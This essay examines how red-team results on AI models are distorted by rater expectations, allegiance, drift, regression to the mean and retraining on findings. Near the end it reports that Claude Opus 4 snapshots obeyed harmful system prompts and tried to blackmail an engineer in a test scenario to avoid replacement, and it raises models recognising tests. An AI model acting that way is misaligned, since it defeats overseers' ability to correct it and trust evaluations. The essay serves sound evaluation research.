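It is less clear how far the specific effects apply to people. The researchers suggest that definitions lower the success rate by triggering safety refusals. If the attacking model is the one refusing, there is no reason to expect human red-teamers to do the same, and they might find a definition helpful. Length was the strongest predictor in the main analysis, but it made no significant difference when the frontier model was the only target. All the success rates also depend on one judge, which may be stricter about some types of harm than others.

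The experiment shows that new wording can move a success rate by several points while the target stays the same. The researchers therefore want red teams to publish their instructions, or at least describe them on the thirteen dimensions. A 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues had already included a question about the instructions in its list for red teams to answer.

### Observers who knew what to expect

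In 1968, the psychologist Maurice Temerlin published an experiment on suggested diagnoses. Psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and graduate students listened to a recorded interview with a man who was really an actor playing a mentally healthy person. Beforehand, they heard a respected colleague remark that the man seemed neurotic but was actually psychotic. Most of the psychiatrists then diagnosed psychosis, as did some of the psychologists and students. Nobody in the control groups, who heard the recording without the remark, diagnosed psychosis.

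The remark cannot have changed the interview, so it must have changed how the listeners judged it. Some of them may have heard nothing psychotic and simply deferred to an eminent colleague. A junior rater who knows what the head of the safety team thinks of a model might defer in the same way.

Expectations seem to affect overall impressions more than counts of specific behaviour. Ronald Kent, Daniel O'Leary and colleagues (1974) showed observers videotapes of children in a classroom, telling some to expect a treatment to reduce disruptive behaviour and others to expect no change. These expectations had little effect on how often the observers recorded particular behaviours, but strongly influenced their overall judgement of whether the treatment had worked. Lipinski (1974), in *The Effects of Expectancy and Parenthood on Observations by Parents*, found the same pattern among parents, who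 gave children worse overall ratings when led to expect bad behaviour.

A more recent experiment on fish also found no bias in simple observations. In *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings* (2020), raters watched the same clips of flatfish reflexes with true and false information about how long the fish had been out of the water. Raters who expected longer exposure to weaken the reflexes did not give lower scores when the stated time was falsely long.

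*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour research, lists four conditions that make bias more likely: a vague definition, a subject that is hard to perceive, a need for subjective judgment and an observer with an interest in the result. The 0-to-4 rating in the Anthropic campaign met at least two of these conditions, because workers decided for themselves what "harmful" meant and how well they had done. Judging whether a reply contains a refusal is much less subjective.

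An experimenter's approval may bias even simple counts. O'Leary, Kent and Kanowitz (1975), in *Shaping Data Collection Congruent with Experimental Hypotheses*, had four observers record classroom behaviour from "baseline" and "treatment" tapes with equal rates of disruption. The observers expected two of the four behaviours to decrease, and the experimenter gave them positive feedback when they reported a decrease. They then recorded those two behaviours less often, while their counts of the other two did not change. A sample of four is tiny, so the result is only suggestive.

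Approval may affect what observers record even when it is given to someone else. In an experiment by Harris and Ciminero, summarised in Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessment & Research*, six observers watched tapes of an interviewer who began praising a client for making eye contact. Three recorded much more eye contact at first, but not when the praise was introduced a second time. Harris and Ciminero warn that checking whether observers agree may not reveal such an effect. In a red-team transcript, an evaluator's triumphant "So you admit it!" might influence a rater in the same way.

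### Experts who believed they were working for one side

Raters may also lean towards whoever hired them. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two standard risk measures, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All of them scored the same four case files, according to Big Think.

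Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that size, if the scores followed a bell curve, a random expert from the prosecution group would give a higher score than a random expert from the defence group about 73% of the time. The side had a larger effect on a measure of psychopathic traits that relies on clinical judgment than on a more standardised measure of reoffending risk.

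The researchers needed the deception because real lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, as Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. Experts also choose which work to accept. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases, but also more likely to turn down capital cases altogether. The two sides' experts in real trials could therefore differ before anyone hires them, whereas in the experiment the researchers chose the side.

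Later experiments have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes how one team produced an allegiance effect in people playing expert witnesses, while another team using the same materials did not. In the paper's own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students each read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, then assessed an ambiguous allegation of child abuse.

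The hiring side explained just under 4% of the variance both in which evidence the participants found most compelling (*p* = 0.047) and in how credible they found the allegation (*p* = 0.060). Only the first effect was significant, but the two are so similar in size that this difference means little. A structured method for comparing alternative explanations had no significant effect on either measure. The letters also argued for their side, so their arguments, rather than loyalty, may have influenced the participants.

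People are poor judges of their own bias. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* cites surveys in which forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants the scores so they could compare themselves with others, but the experts still believed they were unaffected. A red-teamer's assurance that the client did not influence them is therefore weak evidence.

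### What may happen in a red team

Direct experiments on human red-teamers are scarce, and Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to run some. Until then, the effects of instructions and expectations on red teams have to be inferred from studies of clinicians, classroom observers and simulated attackers.

Suppose an evaluator knows which snapshot is newer and assumes it is safer. The evaluator might give up after the first refusal or might enjoy the challenge and try harder, and it is hard to predict which.

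Raters who expect a newer snapshot of a model to be safer are likely to score ambiguous transcripts in its favor. In an invented example, 20 of 100 transcripts are obvious successes for the attacker, 60 are obvious failures and 20 are ambiguous, perhaps because the model gave half an answer with a warning. A rater who thinks they came from the old snapshot counts 12 of the ambiguous ones as successes, and a rater who thinks they came from the new one counts 8. The success rates are 32% and 28%, so the model seems to have improved by four percentage points although the transcripts are identical. If all the raters know which snapshot is new, they may share this bias and still agree closely with one another. Hiding the snapshot's identity, as Ganguli and colleagues did from their crowdworkers, reduces this risk unless raters can guess it from the replies.

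Earlier findings probably affect evaluators more strongly, because they work like examples. If the April team has read the March report, it can start with attacks that worked last time, so its success rate may rise even if the snapshot has not changed. If the developer has since fixed exactly those failures, the team may waste time on them and report a fall in success rate that exaggerates how much safer the model has become. In both cases, the team has less time to look for anything new.

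Reading earlier findings can help raters, for example by teaching them what a coded insult means so that they recognise it next time. A one-sided briefing is riskier. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, participants given the defence's letter rated the case about 13 points easier to assess, on a 100-point scale, than those given the court's letter, which covered both sides. A report that lists only a model's failures might similarly make raters more confident without making them more accurate.

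Payment by the developer could bias results in either direction. The experts in Murrie's experiment could easily guess what a prosecutor wanted, but a developer may want to find many failures before a launch and report few afterwards. A contractor hired to find problems may score borderline replies as successful attacks, especially if each one earns a bonus. Someone helping to show that the finished product is safe may score them as failed attacks.

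Feedback from the developer may influence red-teamers as much as their fee does. At OpenAI, staff decide which findings break a policy. If red-teamers learn which reports the staff welcomed, they may look for more of the same, much as O'Leary's observers reported more of what the experimenter approved of. Comparing the developer's contractors with an independent team would not isolate the effect of payment, because the developer's harshest critics may refuse to work for the company.

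A developer could test this directly with fairly little effort by connecting all the evaluators to one snapshot, telling a random half that it is the new version and telling the rest that it is the old one. Raters would then score the transcripts, each labeled "old" or "new" at random, independently of what the evaluator had been told. If the scores depended on what the evaluators had been told, the evaluators' expectations must have changed the conversations. If the scores depended on the labels, the raters' expectations must have changed how they judged the replies.

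## How scoring standards and evaluators change over time

Suppose a developer repeats a red-team evaluation every month, and the attack success rate falls from 35% in March to 28% in August. Hiding the model snapshots' names stops raters from favouring the newer ones, but raters and evaluators can both change a good deal in five months, which could still account for the fall.

Four changes can alter the trend in scores while the model stays the same. One rater's standard may shift, for example when someone who has read hundreds of offensive transcripts stops counting mild insults as failures. The whole team's standard may shift together, perhaps because its members discuss hard cases in the same chat channel. The team's membership may change, which shifts the average standard even if each rater's standard stays the same. Finally, the evaluators may become more skilled, which raises the attack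 success rate, or tired, which probably lowers it.

A developer can help distinguish these changes by asking raters to rescore an old transcript and by comparing the scores that two long-serving raters gave to the same transcripts.

| Change | Old transcript, scored again | Gap between two long-serving raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater's standard moves | That rater's score changes | Changes if that rater is one of the two |
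| The whole team's standard moves | Everybody's score changes | Stays the same |
| The membership changes | Each rater's score stays the same | Stays the same |
| Evaluators become more skilled or tired | Each rater's score stays the same | Stays the same |

Neither check distinguishes a change in membership from a change in the evaluators, but the developer can look up who scored what.

Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, uses "rater drift" only for a rater's gradual departure from agreed criteria within one scoring session, and calls differences between sessions "scale instability". Most later researchers use "drift" for both, although a rater who tires over an afternoon needs a different remedy from one whose views change over a year.

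### A new reviewer and a flat trend

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, give an unusually clear example of a change in membership. They studied Zara, an AI agent that holds live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Although nobody was attacking Zara, the firm shared a red team's problem of repeatedly scoring recorded conversations with a system that kept changing.

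Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 interviews in 14 batches, usually about two weeks apart. Their form had nine categories, including response delays, speech pacing, frozen video and conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine category scores into an index and expressed it in standard deviations. Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and took roughly half of each batch. Reviewer C scored part of a single batch.

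On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. The batch that an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%. Who marked an interview therefore predicted its score much better than when it took place.

The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over the five months. Zhang and Esposito then fitted a term for each batch and a term for each reviewer, similar to the severity term in a static Rasch model. After they adjusted for differences between reviewers, the trend was 0.102 standard deviations a month. After smoothing some of the noise between batches, they estimate that the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations from 29 March to 10 August.

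For the period from 9 May to 10 August, they split the change in the raw average into two parts:

> raw change = adjusted change + change in the mix of reviewers
>
> +0.13 ≈ +0.48 − 0.34

The last figure reflects the change in reviewers. Reviewer A scored every interview on 9 May, but Reviewer B scored 112 of the 260 interviews (43%) on 10 August, and 0.43 × −0.79 = −0.34. The two parts add up to 0.14 instead of 0.13 because of rounding. A manager who looked only at the raw averages would have seen about a quarter of the improvement.

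The two reviewers disagreed mainly on judgments of degree. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on delays, which required deciding how long a pause is too long. They agreed on whether the video froze and whether the sound matched the picture. On the same batches, B was also 2.2 percentage points less likely than A to report a critical failure, so adjusting all of B's scores by a single number for strictness would have made the critical-failure figures worse. Red-team reviewers would probably also agree more on whether a model refused than on how harmful its reply was.

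The adjusted rise may differ from Zara's actual improvement because the candidates also changed. Software jobs grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and Zhang and Esposito had no information about the individual candidates in the recordings. The reviewers also scored their overall impression separately from 1 to 10, and those scores showed no clear upward trend.

From May to September, support tickets about interviews, written by people who never saw the form, fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This is some evidence of the change, but it is better evidence of the direction than of the size, because only some people who have a bad interview complain.

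### How long a result stays current

Zhang and Esposito also asked how soon an evaluation of Zara went out of date. They compared the adjusted scores with the firm's software release records and found that much of the change in scores had happened between releases. This unexplained change had a standard deviation of 0.086 in a typical week.

If each week's movement is independent of the last, the variances add up. The squared weekly figure is about 0.0074, and the published forecasts imply a variance of about 0.003 at the time of the last batch, so

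> variance after *s* weeks ≈ 0.003 + 0.0074*s*

The largest change around any release was 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.04 when squared. The uncertainty reaches 0.04 when *s* = (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074, or about five weeks. By then the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had occurred since the last evaluation.

The five-week figure is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks. The formula also assumes that the index changed a little every week, but it actually moved in a few steps. If the calculation excludes both the releases and one step in late May, the estimated weekly movement drops to zero. Another developer could reuse the method but would have little reason to adopt the five-week figure.

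Unlike a frozen model snapshot, a deployed product can drift in this way because its supplier may update the model without renaming it and because the product's users change.

### Drift that all the raters share

The largest jump in Zara's adjusted scores was 0.34 standard deviations, between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. It came seven weeks after the last release and just after Reviewer B arrived. Zhang and Esposito suggest that a delayed effect of the April release, an unrecorded change to the software or a different mix of candidates may have caused it.

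The reviewers may also have changed, though their overlap rules out one version of this. If Reviewer A alone had become 0.34 more lenient, the gap between A and B should have widened by about that much, but it narrowed from 0.66 to 0.53. Both reviewers could still have become more lenient by the same amount, perhaps while working out how to share the job, since that would produce the same jump without changing the gap.

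More overlap cannot solve this problem. In an invented example, two raters score conversations with a model for safety:

| | March | August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Rater B | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The gap between the two raters is half a point in both months, so correcting for severity works well and gives a half-point gain for the model. But the table would contain the same four numbers if the model had not changed and both raters had become half a point more generous. More raters would not help if they had all drifted together. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this and assume that their reviewers had no common drift. Their data give some reason to doubt that assumption, because the gap between reviewers A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 over nine batches, more than chance would easily explain. If the reviewers' standards changed relative to each other, they may well have also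 drifted in the same direction.

An anchor transcript can reveal shared drift. It is a fixed conversation that raters score again at intervals. The words on the page stay the same, so any lasting change in the score must come from the people reading them. Suppose that in August the two raters also rescore a set of the March transcripts, mixed in with the new ones, and now give them 2.4 and 1.9. Their standards have moved by 0.4 points, which leaves 0.1 for the model:

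> change in the model = change in scores − change in anchor scores = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1

If micro1 has kept its recordings from March, it could still run this check.

Examiners have long used anchors. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, describe a trial during the marking of a large American school exam. Each essay normally got only one rating, so markers had no essays in common. A panel of experienced markers chose benchmark essays and agreed on their scores beforehand, and the organisers gave copies to the markers during the live session. The researchers could then compare markers with each other and check each marker against a fixed standard over time.

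Another method is to rescore old material. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, the researchers had the first year's papers from a statewide test rescored to adjust the second year's results for changes in scoring.

Anchor transcripts have several weaknesses. A rater who remembers giving a transcript a 2 may repeat the score to be consistent, which hides the drift. Anchors also become outdated as the systems being tested change. A set of insults from an old chatbot can show that raters still judge insults as they used to, but it is little evidence of how they judge an agent that deletes somebody's files. One anchor is not enough, because a rater's score for the same transcript varies randomly from day to day.

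### Drift in examination marking

Researchers who study examinations have found several kinds of drift, and correcting for severity removes only some of them. Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen followed raters in a large assessment programme over eight days, according to their abstract in *IOMW9* (1997). Zhang and Esposito cite Congdon and McQueen's full paper (2000) as evidence that a rater's severity drifts. A severity estimate from the first day may therefore be a poor basis for correcting scores from the last.

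Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, studied more than severity, using ratings from the 2002 American exam in the same subject. Some raters became more or less accurate as the marking went on. Others changed how they used particular points on the scale. A red-team rater who gradually stops giving 4s, for instance, might keep the same average by also giving fewer 0s, and a check on average severity would not detect the change.

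Experience does not seem to prevent rater drift. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) compared novices, experienced raters and team leaders marking an English essay. The three groups were about equally accurate and changed in similar ways over time, but accuracy varied significantly among individual raters.

Raters may also drift towards one another. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods while supervisors received feedback and passed it on. The raters moved towards the average. Some movement of this kind can be due to chance, because the raters who look most extreme in one period are partly those whose estimates were off by chance. If the movement is real, agreement improves, but a correction based on the first period will later be too large. If two raters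 start 0.5 points apart and end 0.2 apart, subtracting 0.5 at the end creates a gap of 0.3 in the opposite direction.

Over several years, rater turnover matters more. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) follows the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters were not stable, so one year's figures did not reliably predict the next year's. The group as a whole was more stable when most members returned, and less stable after "cultural shocks", the paper's term for times when few returned and many newcomers joined. This is a problem for red teams that hire new contractors for every release.

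Drift is sometimes too small to worry about. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises work by Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, who used expert-scored benchmark answers to check raters over three years of a multi-state test. They found that raters' strictness or leniency had minimal impact on students' scores. However, a small red team may not monitor its raters as closely as large testing programmes do.

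### Drift in clinics and among unwatched observers

Drug trials for depression depend on interviewers applying a rating scale consistently for months or years. Yet of 63 trial reports that two leading psychiatric journals published between 1996 and 2000, only three mentioned rater drift.

Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues (2011), in *Quantifying rater drift on the HAM-D*, measured drift among 167 raters using a common depression scale. The raters scored two videotaped interviews after their initial training, and the researchers compared the results with data from 12 months later. Agreement among the raters, measured as an intraclass correlation (roughly, the share of variance that reflects real differences between patients), barely fell, from 0.752 to 0.730, but agreement with expert scores fell from 99.3% to 87%. Tracking only agreement among the raters would therefore have missed most of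 the change. Rothman and colleagues add that only some of the raters drifted, rather than the whole group together.

*Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* reports a more reassuring result for practitioners who rate how well children are functioning. Their total scores had an average correlation of 0.990 with the reference scores after training, 0.989 a year later and 0.986 after three years. However, correlations are poor at detecting drift in severity, because they would have been the same if every practitioner had begun to score every child ten points higher. The number of practitioners also fell from 315 to 193 by the third year, and those who remained may have been the more careful ones.

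These practitioners also knew they were taking a certification exercise. In 1973, the psychologists Paul Taplin and John Reid told observers different things about whether anyone would check their work, and found that the observers were less reliable when they believed nobody was monitoring them. A rater who knows which transcripts a colleague will also read, or who recognises an anchor, may score those transcripts with special care and hurry through the rest. The measured reliability would then be too high for the unchecked transcripts.

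Some current trials schedule their checks in advance. The protocol of *A randomized controlled trial to compare the effects of time-restricted eating*, a study of diet in bipolar disorder, calls for monthly reviews of randomly chosen recordings and retraining if the reviewers find drift. Random selection helps with Taplin and Reid's problem, since the interviewers can't know which recordings will be reviewed. In *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis*, a trial coordinator also rates each assessor's interviews until the two agree more than 80% of the time, and repeats this every four to six months.

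Both designs can leave shared drift undetected. If the coordinator's standard drifts, the procedure trains the other raters to match it. Retraining also changes the standard mid-study. That is sensible for patients not yet rated, but someone has to record the date, or later analysts may mistake the effect of retraining for a change in the patients.

### Rasch models with a clock

The static Rasch model gives each rater one severity for the whole study. Several researchers have replaced it with a separate severity for each period, but estimating every period from scratch wastes information, because a rater who was strict on Monday is likely to be strict on Tuesday. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, links the periods:

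> βᵣₜ ~ N(βᵣ,ₜ₋₁, σᵣ)

Here βᵣₜ is the severity of rater *r* in period *t*. The model centers it on the previous period's value, and σᵣ is the typical size of the change between periods. A rater with σᵣ close to zero is stable, and one with a large σᵣ needs monitoring. Uto reports that linking each period's severity to the previous one makes the estimates more accurate.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, model a faster process. In their version, severity depends on the case that the rater read just before:

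> expected severity now = usual severity + ρ × level of the previous case

A rater's ρ measures how strongly the previous case affects their next score. When ρ is positive, a rater who has just seen a very harmful transcript tends to give the next one a lower harm score. Suppose ρ = 0.3 and the rater would normally have a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring harm scores. After a transcript two logits above average in harm, the log-odds fall by 0.6 and the chance drops to about 35%. After a transcript two logits below average, the chance rises to about 65%.

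The model also lets discrimination (how sharply scores respond to real differences between cases) change with practice or fatigue. It has no term for a long-term trend in severity, so it complements Uto's model but can't replace it.

Mignemi and colleagues analysed ratings from 100 people who had each smelled ten odours at home and rated them for qualities such as pleasantness and warmth. The average discrimination factor rose from about 0.86 for the first odour to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05. The raters apparently improved with practice and perhaps tired a little at the end. A red-team rater's scores for the first few transcripts may be similarly unreliable.

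The evidence that the previous odour mattered is weaker. Some raters had very large estimates of ρ, but the intervals for those estimates included zero. Adding both order effects improved the model's predictive accuracy score by only 13.8 points, while other additions, such as letting a rater be stricter about particular odours, had improved it by about 1,500. Each person rated only ten odours, which is not much data for estimating a personal ρ. A rater who reads hundreds of transcripts would provide a better test.

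Better statistical models do not remove the problem of shared drift. Essay examiners can detect it because all the essays exist before marking starts. If they mark the essays in random order and the average falls from Monday to Friday, the markers must have changed. A red team that scores each month's transcripts as they arrive can't draw the same conclusion from a change in the average, because the August transcripts come from a different model snapshot. For a fair comparison, the team can save the earlier month's transcripts and have raters score them in August, mixed in random order with the August transcripts, but the developer will have to wait until then for the results.

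### A standard that changed after half a day

Organisers can also change standards deliberately. At Generative Red Team 2, a public event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, participants reported flaws in a language model. Judges compared these reports with the model card, which describes how the model is supposed to behave. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains what the organisers changed after half a day of judging.

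The organisers had wanted statistical arguments that the model was systematically unsafe in some area, but many participants had sent single prompts that produced a bad reply. AI Village points out that this is easy with a probabilistic system, because even a model that behaves properly 99% of the time will fail about once in a hundred tries. The organisers kept the demanding standard, raised its reward tenfold to $500, and added a lower tier that paid $50 for a valid prompt that violated the model card.

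The judges then went back over every report they had already received and paid more than 20 bounties. Most were for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, so the organisers excluded jailbreaks from the lower tier from then on.

Reopening the earlier decisions was right, because otherwise two identical reports could have had different outcomes depending on whether they arrived before or after lunch. A chart of accepted reports would then have wrongly suggested that the model got worse in the afternoon. The rule on jailbreaks recreated part of the problem, because a jailbreak that could earn $50 on the first morning could no longer earn it on the second day. Anyone counting successes over the whole event would have to apply one version of the rules to all the reports.

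Even that would not make the two days comparable. Participants on the second day knew that single jailbreaks no longer earned anything and that a broader argument was worth ten times as much, so they had good reason to try different things. Judges who rescore a report under new rules still can't find out what the participant would have tried if those rules had applied from the start.

### Evaluators who learn or tire

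Evaluators also change even when the rules stay the same. AI Village noticed that some newcomers could produce individual bad outputs but would have needed much more time to build a general case. In the Anthropic campaign, the busiest workers made about 620 attempts each and very likely learned something along the way.

Anchor transcripts cannot detect changes in how evaluators test a model, because the conversations in them are already over. Retesting an old snapshot of the model can. For example, the same people might test the current snapshot in March, then test both that snapshot and the newer one in August. A single rater would then score all the transcripts together in random order.

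| | Success rate in March | Success rate in August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March snapshot | 30% | 42% |
| August snapshot | – | 30% |

In these invented figures, the monthly success rate stays at 30%, but by August the evaluators succeed in 42% of conversations with the March snapshot. They have become 12 points more effective, and against equally skilled evaluators, the August snapshot is 12 points safer than the March one. A developer who looked only at the monthly trend might conclude that five months of safety training had achieved nothing.

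The evaluators may have learned tricks that work only on the March snapshot, in which case the 42% overstates both their general progress and the new model's advantage. A developer can check by recruiting people who have never tested either snapshot and randomly assigning each person to one of them. Newcomers will probably find fewer failures in both, but earlier practice on one snapshot won't skew the comparison.

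Fatigue builds up over hours, so the order of the conversations matters more than the month in which they take place. If every evaluator tests the old snapshot in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the new one may look safer because the evaluators are tired. Randomizing the order, which is already necessary because evaluators learn as they go, also spreads the effects of fatigue across both snapshots.

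## What happens when the findings are used to retrain the model

Most red-team evaluations lead to changes in the model they test, so later rounds test a model shaped partly by earlier findings. Evaluators probe a snapshot and flag its failures, the developer adds training data or changes the training method, and the evaluators probe the next snapshot to see whether the fix worked.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta retrained its chat model on red-team findings. Over several months, more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and creative writing, attacked successive versions of the model. After each exercise, the developers used the conversations for further training. On average, a new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had caused failures in earlier exercises. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the number of successful attack prompts per person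 per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The model probably did improve, but these figures are not enough to determine by how much.

### A missing dataset

Retraining on red-team findings works best when the model's developer can trace a failure to its cause. In 2025, staff at Anthropic probed early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 and found that the snapshots often obeyed harmful system prompts, the instructions a developer supplies before a conversation starts. In simulated environments, the snapshots would help buy stolen identities or plan attacks on infrastructure if the system prompt invited them to. While investigating, the staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts.

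This finding does not depend on who conducted the conversations or how strictly anyone scored them, because the staff could check the training data directly. The dataset also predated the probes, so restoring it could not have fitted the model to the evaluators' wording.

The system card describes the omission as only part of the cause, and the staff had to change the training in several other ways. In one test, the model had a system prompt with instructions to sell sham medical products through a medical advice app. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models had.

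### Regression to the mean

Few failures are caused by a missing file, so the developer usually adds training data about the flagged failures, reruns the same probes and counts how many still fail. That count can drop sharply even if the training had no effect.

Suppose a team has 200 probes, and each one makes the model fail 10% of the time. One run flags about 20 of them. If the team reruns those 20 on the unchanged model, about 2 produce failures again, so failures seem to have fallen by 90%.

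Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The 20 flagged probes were no worse than the other 180, but by chance the model did worse than usual on them in the first run and about average in the second. Raters add to the effect, because a strict rater is more likely to flag a borderline transcript, and the transcript from the second run will probably go to someone less strict.

The effect is smaller when some probes really are worse than others. In each row below, the first run flags about 20 of 200 probes, and the team then reruns the flagged ones on an unchanged model.

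| Probes | Flagged probes that fail again | Apparent improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 200 fail 10% of the time | 2 | 90% |
| 180 fail 5% of the time, 20 fail 55% of the time | 6.5 | 68% |
| 180 never fail, 20 always fail | 20 | 0% |

If *p* is the overall failure rate and κ is the kappa between two complete runs of the probes on the same model, then

> share of flagged probes that fail again = *p* + (1 − *p*)κ

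In the second row, *p* is 0.10 and κ is 0.25, which gives 0.325, or 6.5 probes out of 20. A team that has never measured test-retest reliability on an unchanged model cannot tell which row applies to it.

Meta's 90% figure has this problem, since the account of the red-teaming mentions no rerun of the old prompts on the old model. Some red-teamers described approaches that worked reliably, so many of the prompts would probably have worked again. If half would have, the failure rate on those prompts fell from 50% to 10%, not from 100% to 10%, which would still be a large improvement.

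A developer can remove the illusion by also rerunning the flagged probes on the old snapshot, or by comparing the two snapshots on all 200 probes. Otherwise, chance also affects what the developer tries to fix. In the first row, the new training data would cover 20 topics that were no more dangerous than the rest.

Choosing between snapshots has a similar effect. If ten snapshots all fail 10% of the time and the developer tests each with 200 probes, the best of the ten will typically show about 14 failures. The developer would release it with a measured failure rate of 7%, although its true rate is 10%.

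### Learning the evaluator's habits

A fix can also pass every rerun but work only against probes written by the same people. Research on this problem predates modern chatbots. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested BERT, a small language model of the time, on three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points when it was given the identity of each example's writer, although on one dataset the rise could easily have been due to chance. BERT could also identify many of the most prolific writers from their text alone.

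The researchers then tested BERT on writers whose work it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions from groups of new writers than on a random sample of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell in only about half the cases.

Geva and colleagues tested whether BERT did worse on new writers because their questions were harder. They took the writers with the most examples one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples from the test set into the training data. On OpenBookQA and a set of common-sense questions, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the examples were not especially hard, and BERT had needed training examples from that writer. On the third dataset, MNLI, accuracy barely changed. MNLI has about 400,000 examples by 380 people, while OpenBookQA has 5,457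 by 84, and Geva and colleagues suggest that the larger, more evenly shared dataset made BERT less dependent on individual writers.

Red-team data can be just as concentrated, since about 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts in the Anthropic campaign. A model trained on its failures against them could learn to refuse requests phrased in their style, and the same workers would then find it much safer. Current models could do this more or less than BERT did, because they are better both at recognising a writer's style and at learning the general rule behind the examples.

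Later studies have found related problems in preference models, also called reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines features of replies that these models rely on too heavily and looks for their origins in widely used training data. It concludes that standard RLHF can magnify small quirks in the data. Because these quirks are measured across a whole dataset, the study does not show that a model has learned one person's habits.

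The labels can also depend heavily on which annotators a developer keeps. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Training on the full set would have taught a model the opposite verdict on those prompts.

The usual preference model ignores such differences, because it assumes that all annotators share the same preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, describes a common refinement that gives each annotator a number β:

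> log-odds of preferring reply A to reply B = β × (reward of A − reward of B)

Annotators with a high β usually choose the reply that is higher in the shared ranking, and those with a β near zero choose almost at random. But each annotator has the same β for every topic, so a minority opinion about one subject can be mistaken for noise, as it can with a single correction for severity.

### The dispute over Claude 4

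A model can learn a developer's own tests, just as it can learn one evaluator's style. Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4 throughout fine-tuning, and soon after the model's release in May 2025, a critic argued online that this weakened the results. If a developer runs the same tests on successive snapshots, adjusts the training and stops when most of the tests pass, the released model is bound to pass most of them. A model would also pass if it had learned only the tested cases, or if it recognised tests and behaved well until its release.

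Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safe snapshot passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. If the developer tests once, a pass multiplies the odds that the snapshot is safe by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If the developer keeps retraining until the snapshot passes, nearly every snapshot eventually will, so a pass barely changes the odds. It can't show whether the retraining made the model safer, though it may well have.

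One of the assessment's authors replied that the team had mostly searched for new inputs that would make the model misbehave, rather than repeating a fixed list. The author said the team had also documented some problems without trying to fix them directly. For example, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being replaced. The team did not understand why, and it considered training on similar scenarios too narrow a fix. The author added that the case for releasing the model rested mainly on its limited ability to cause a catastrophe, not on its passing these tests.

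The reply is a fairly good answer to the charge of memorised test cases, but not to the general argument. The author conceded that a developer that retrains until its best red-teamers find nothing has the same problem, only later, and said that the team had not taken the process very far with this model. Another team member acknowledged that the team had not set aside any tests to use only at the end.

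The system card mentions that the training included a small number of prompts derived from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests. In a later risk report, Anthropic (2025) puts the number at a few dozen and says its staff saw no appreciable change, even in the behaviours that the prompts targeted. Staff also kept adding new tests during training, so these prompts probably did not spoil the evaluation.

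According to the same report, the test results mainly influenced broader decisions, such as how much harmlessness training to use. This influence is harder to measure because staff who know which tests a snapshot failed may choose methods that help with those tests, even if no test prompt enters the training data.

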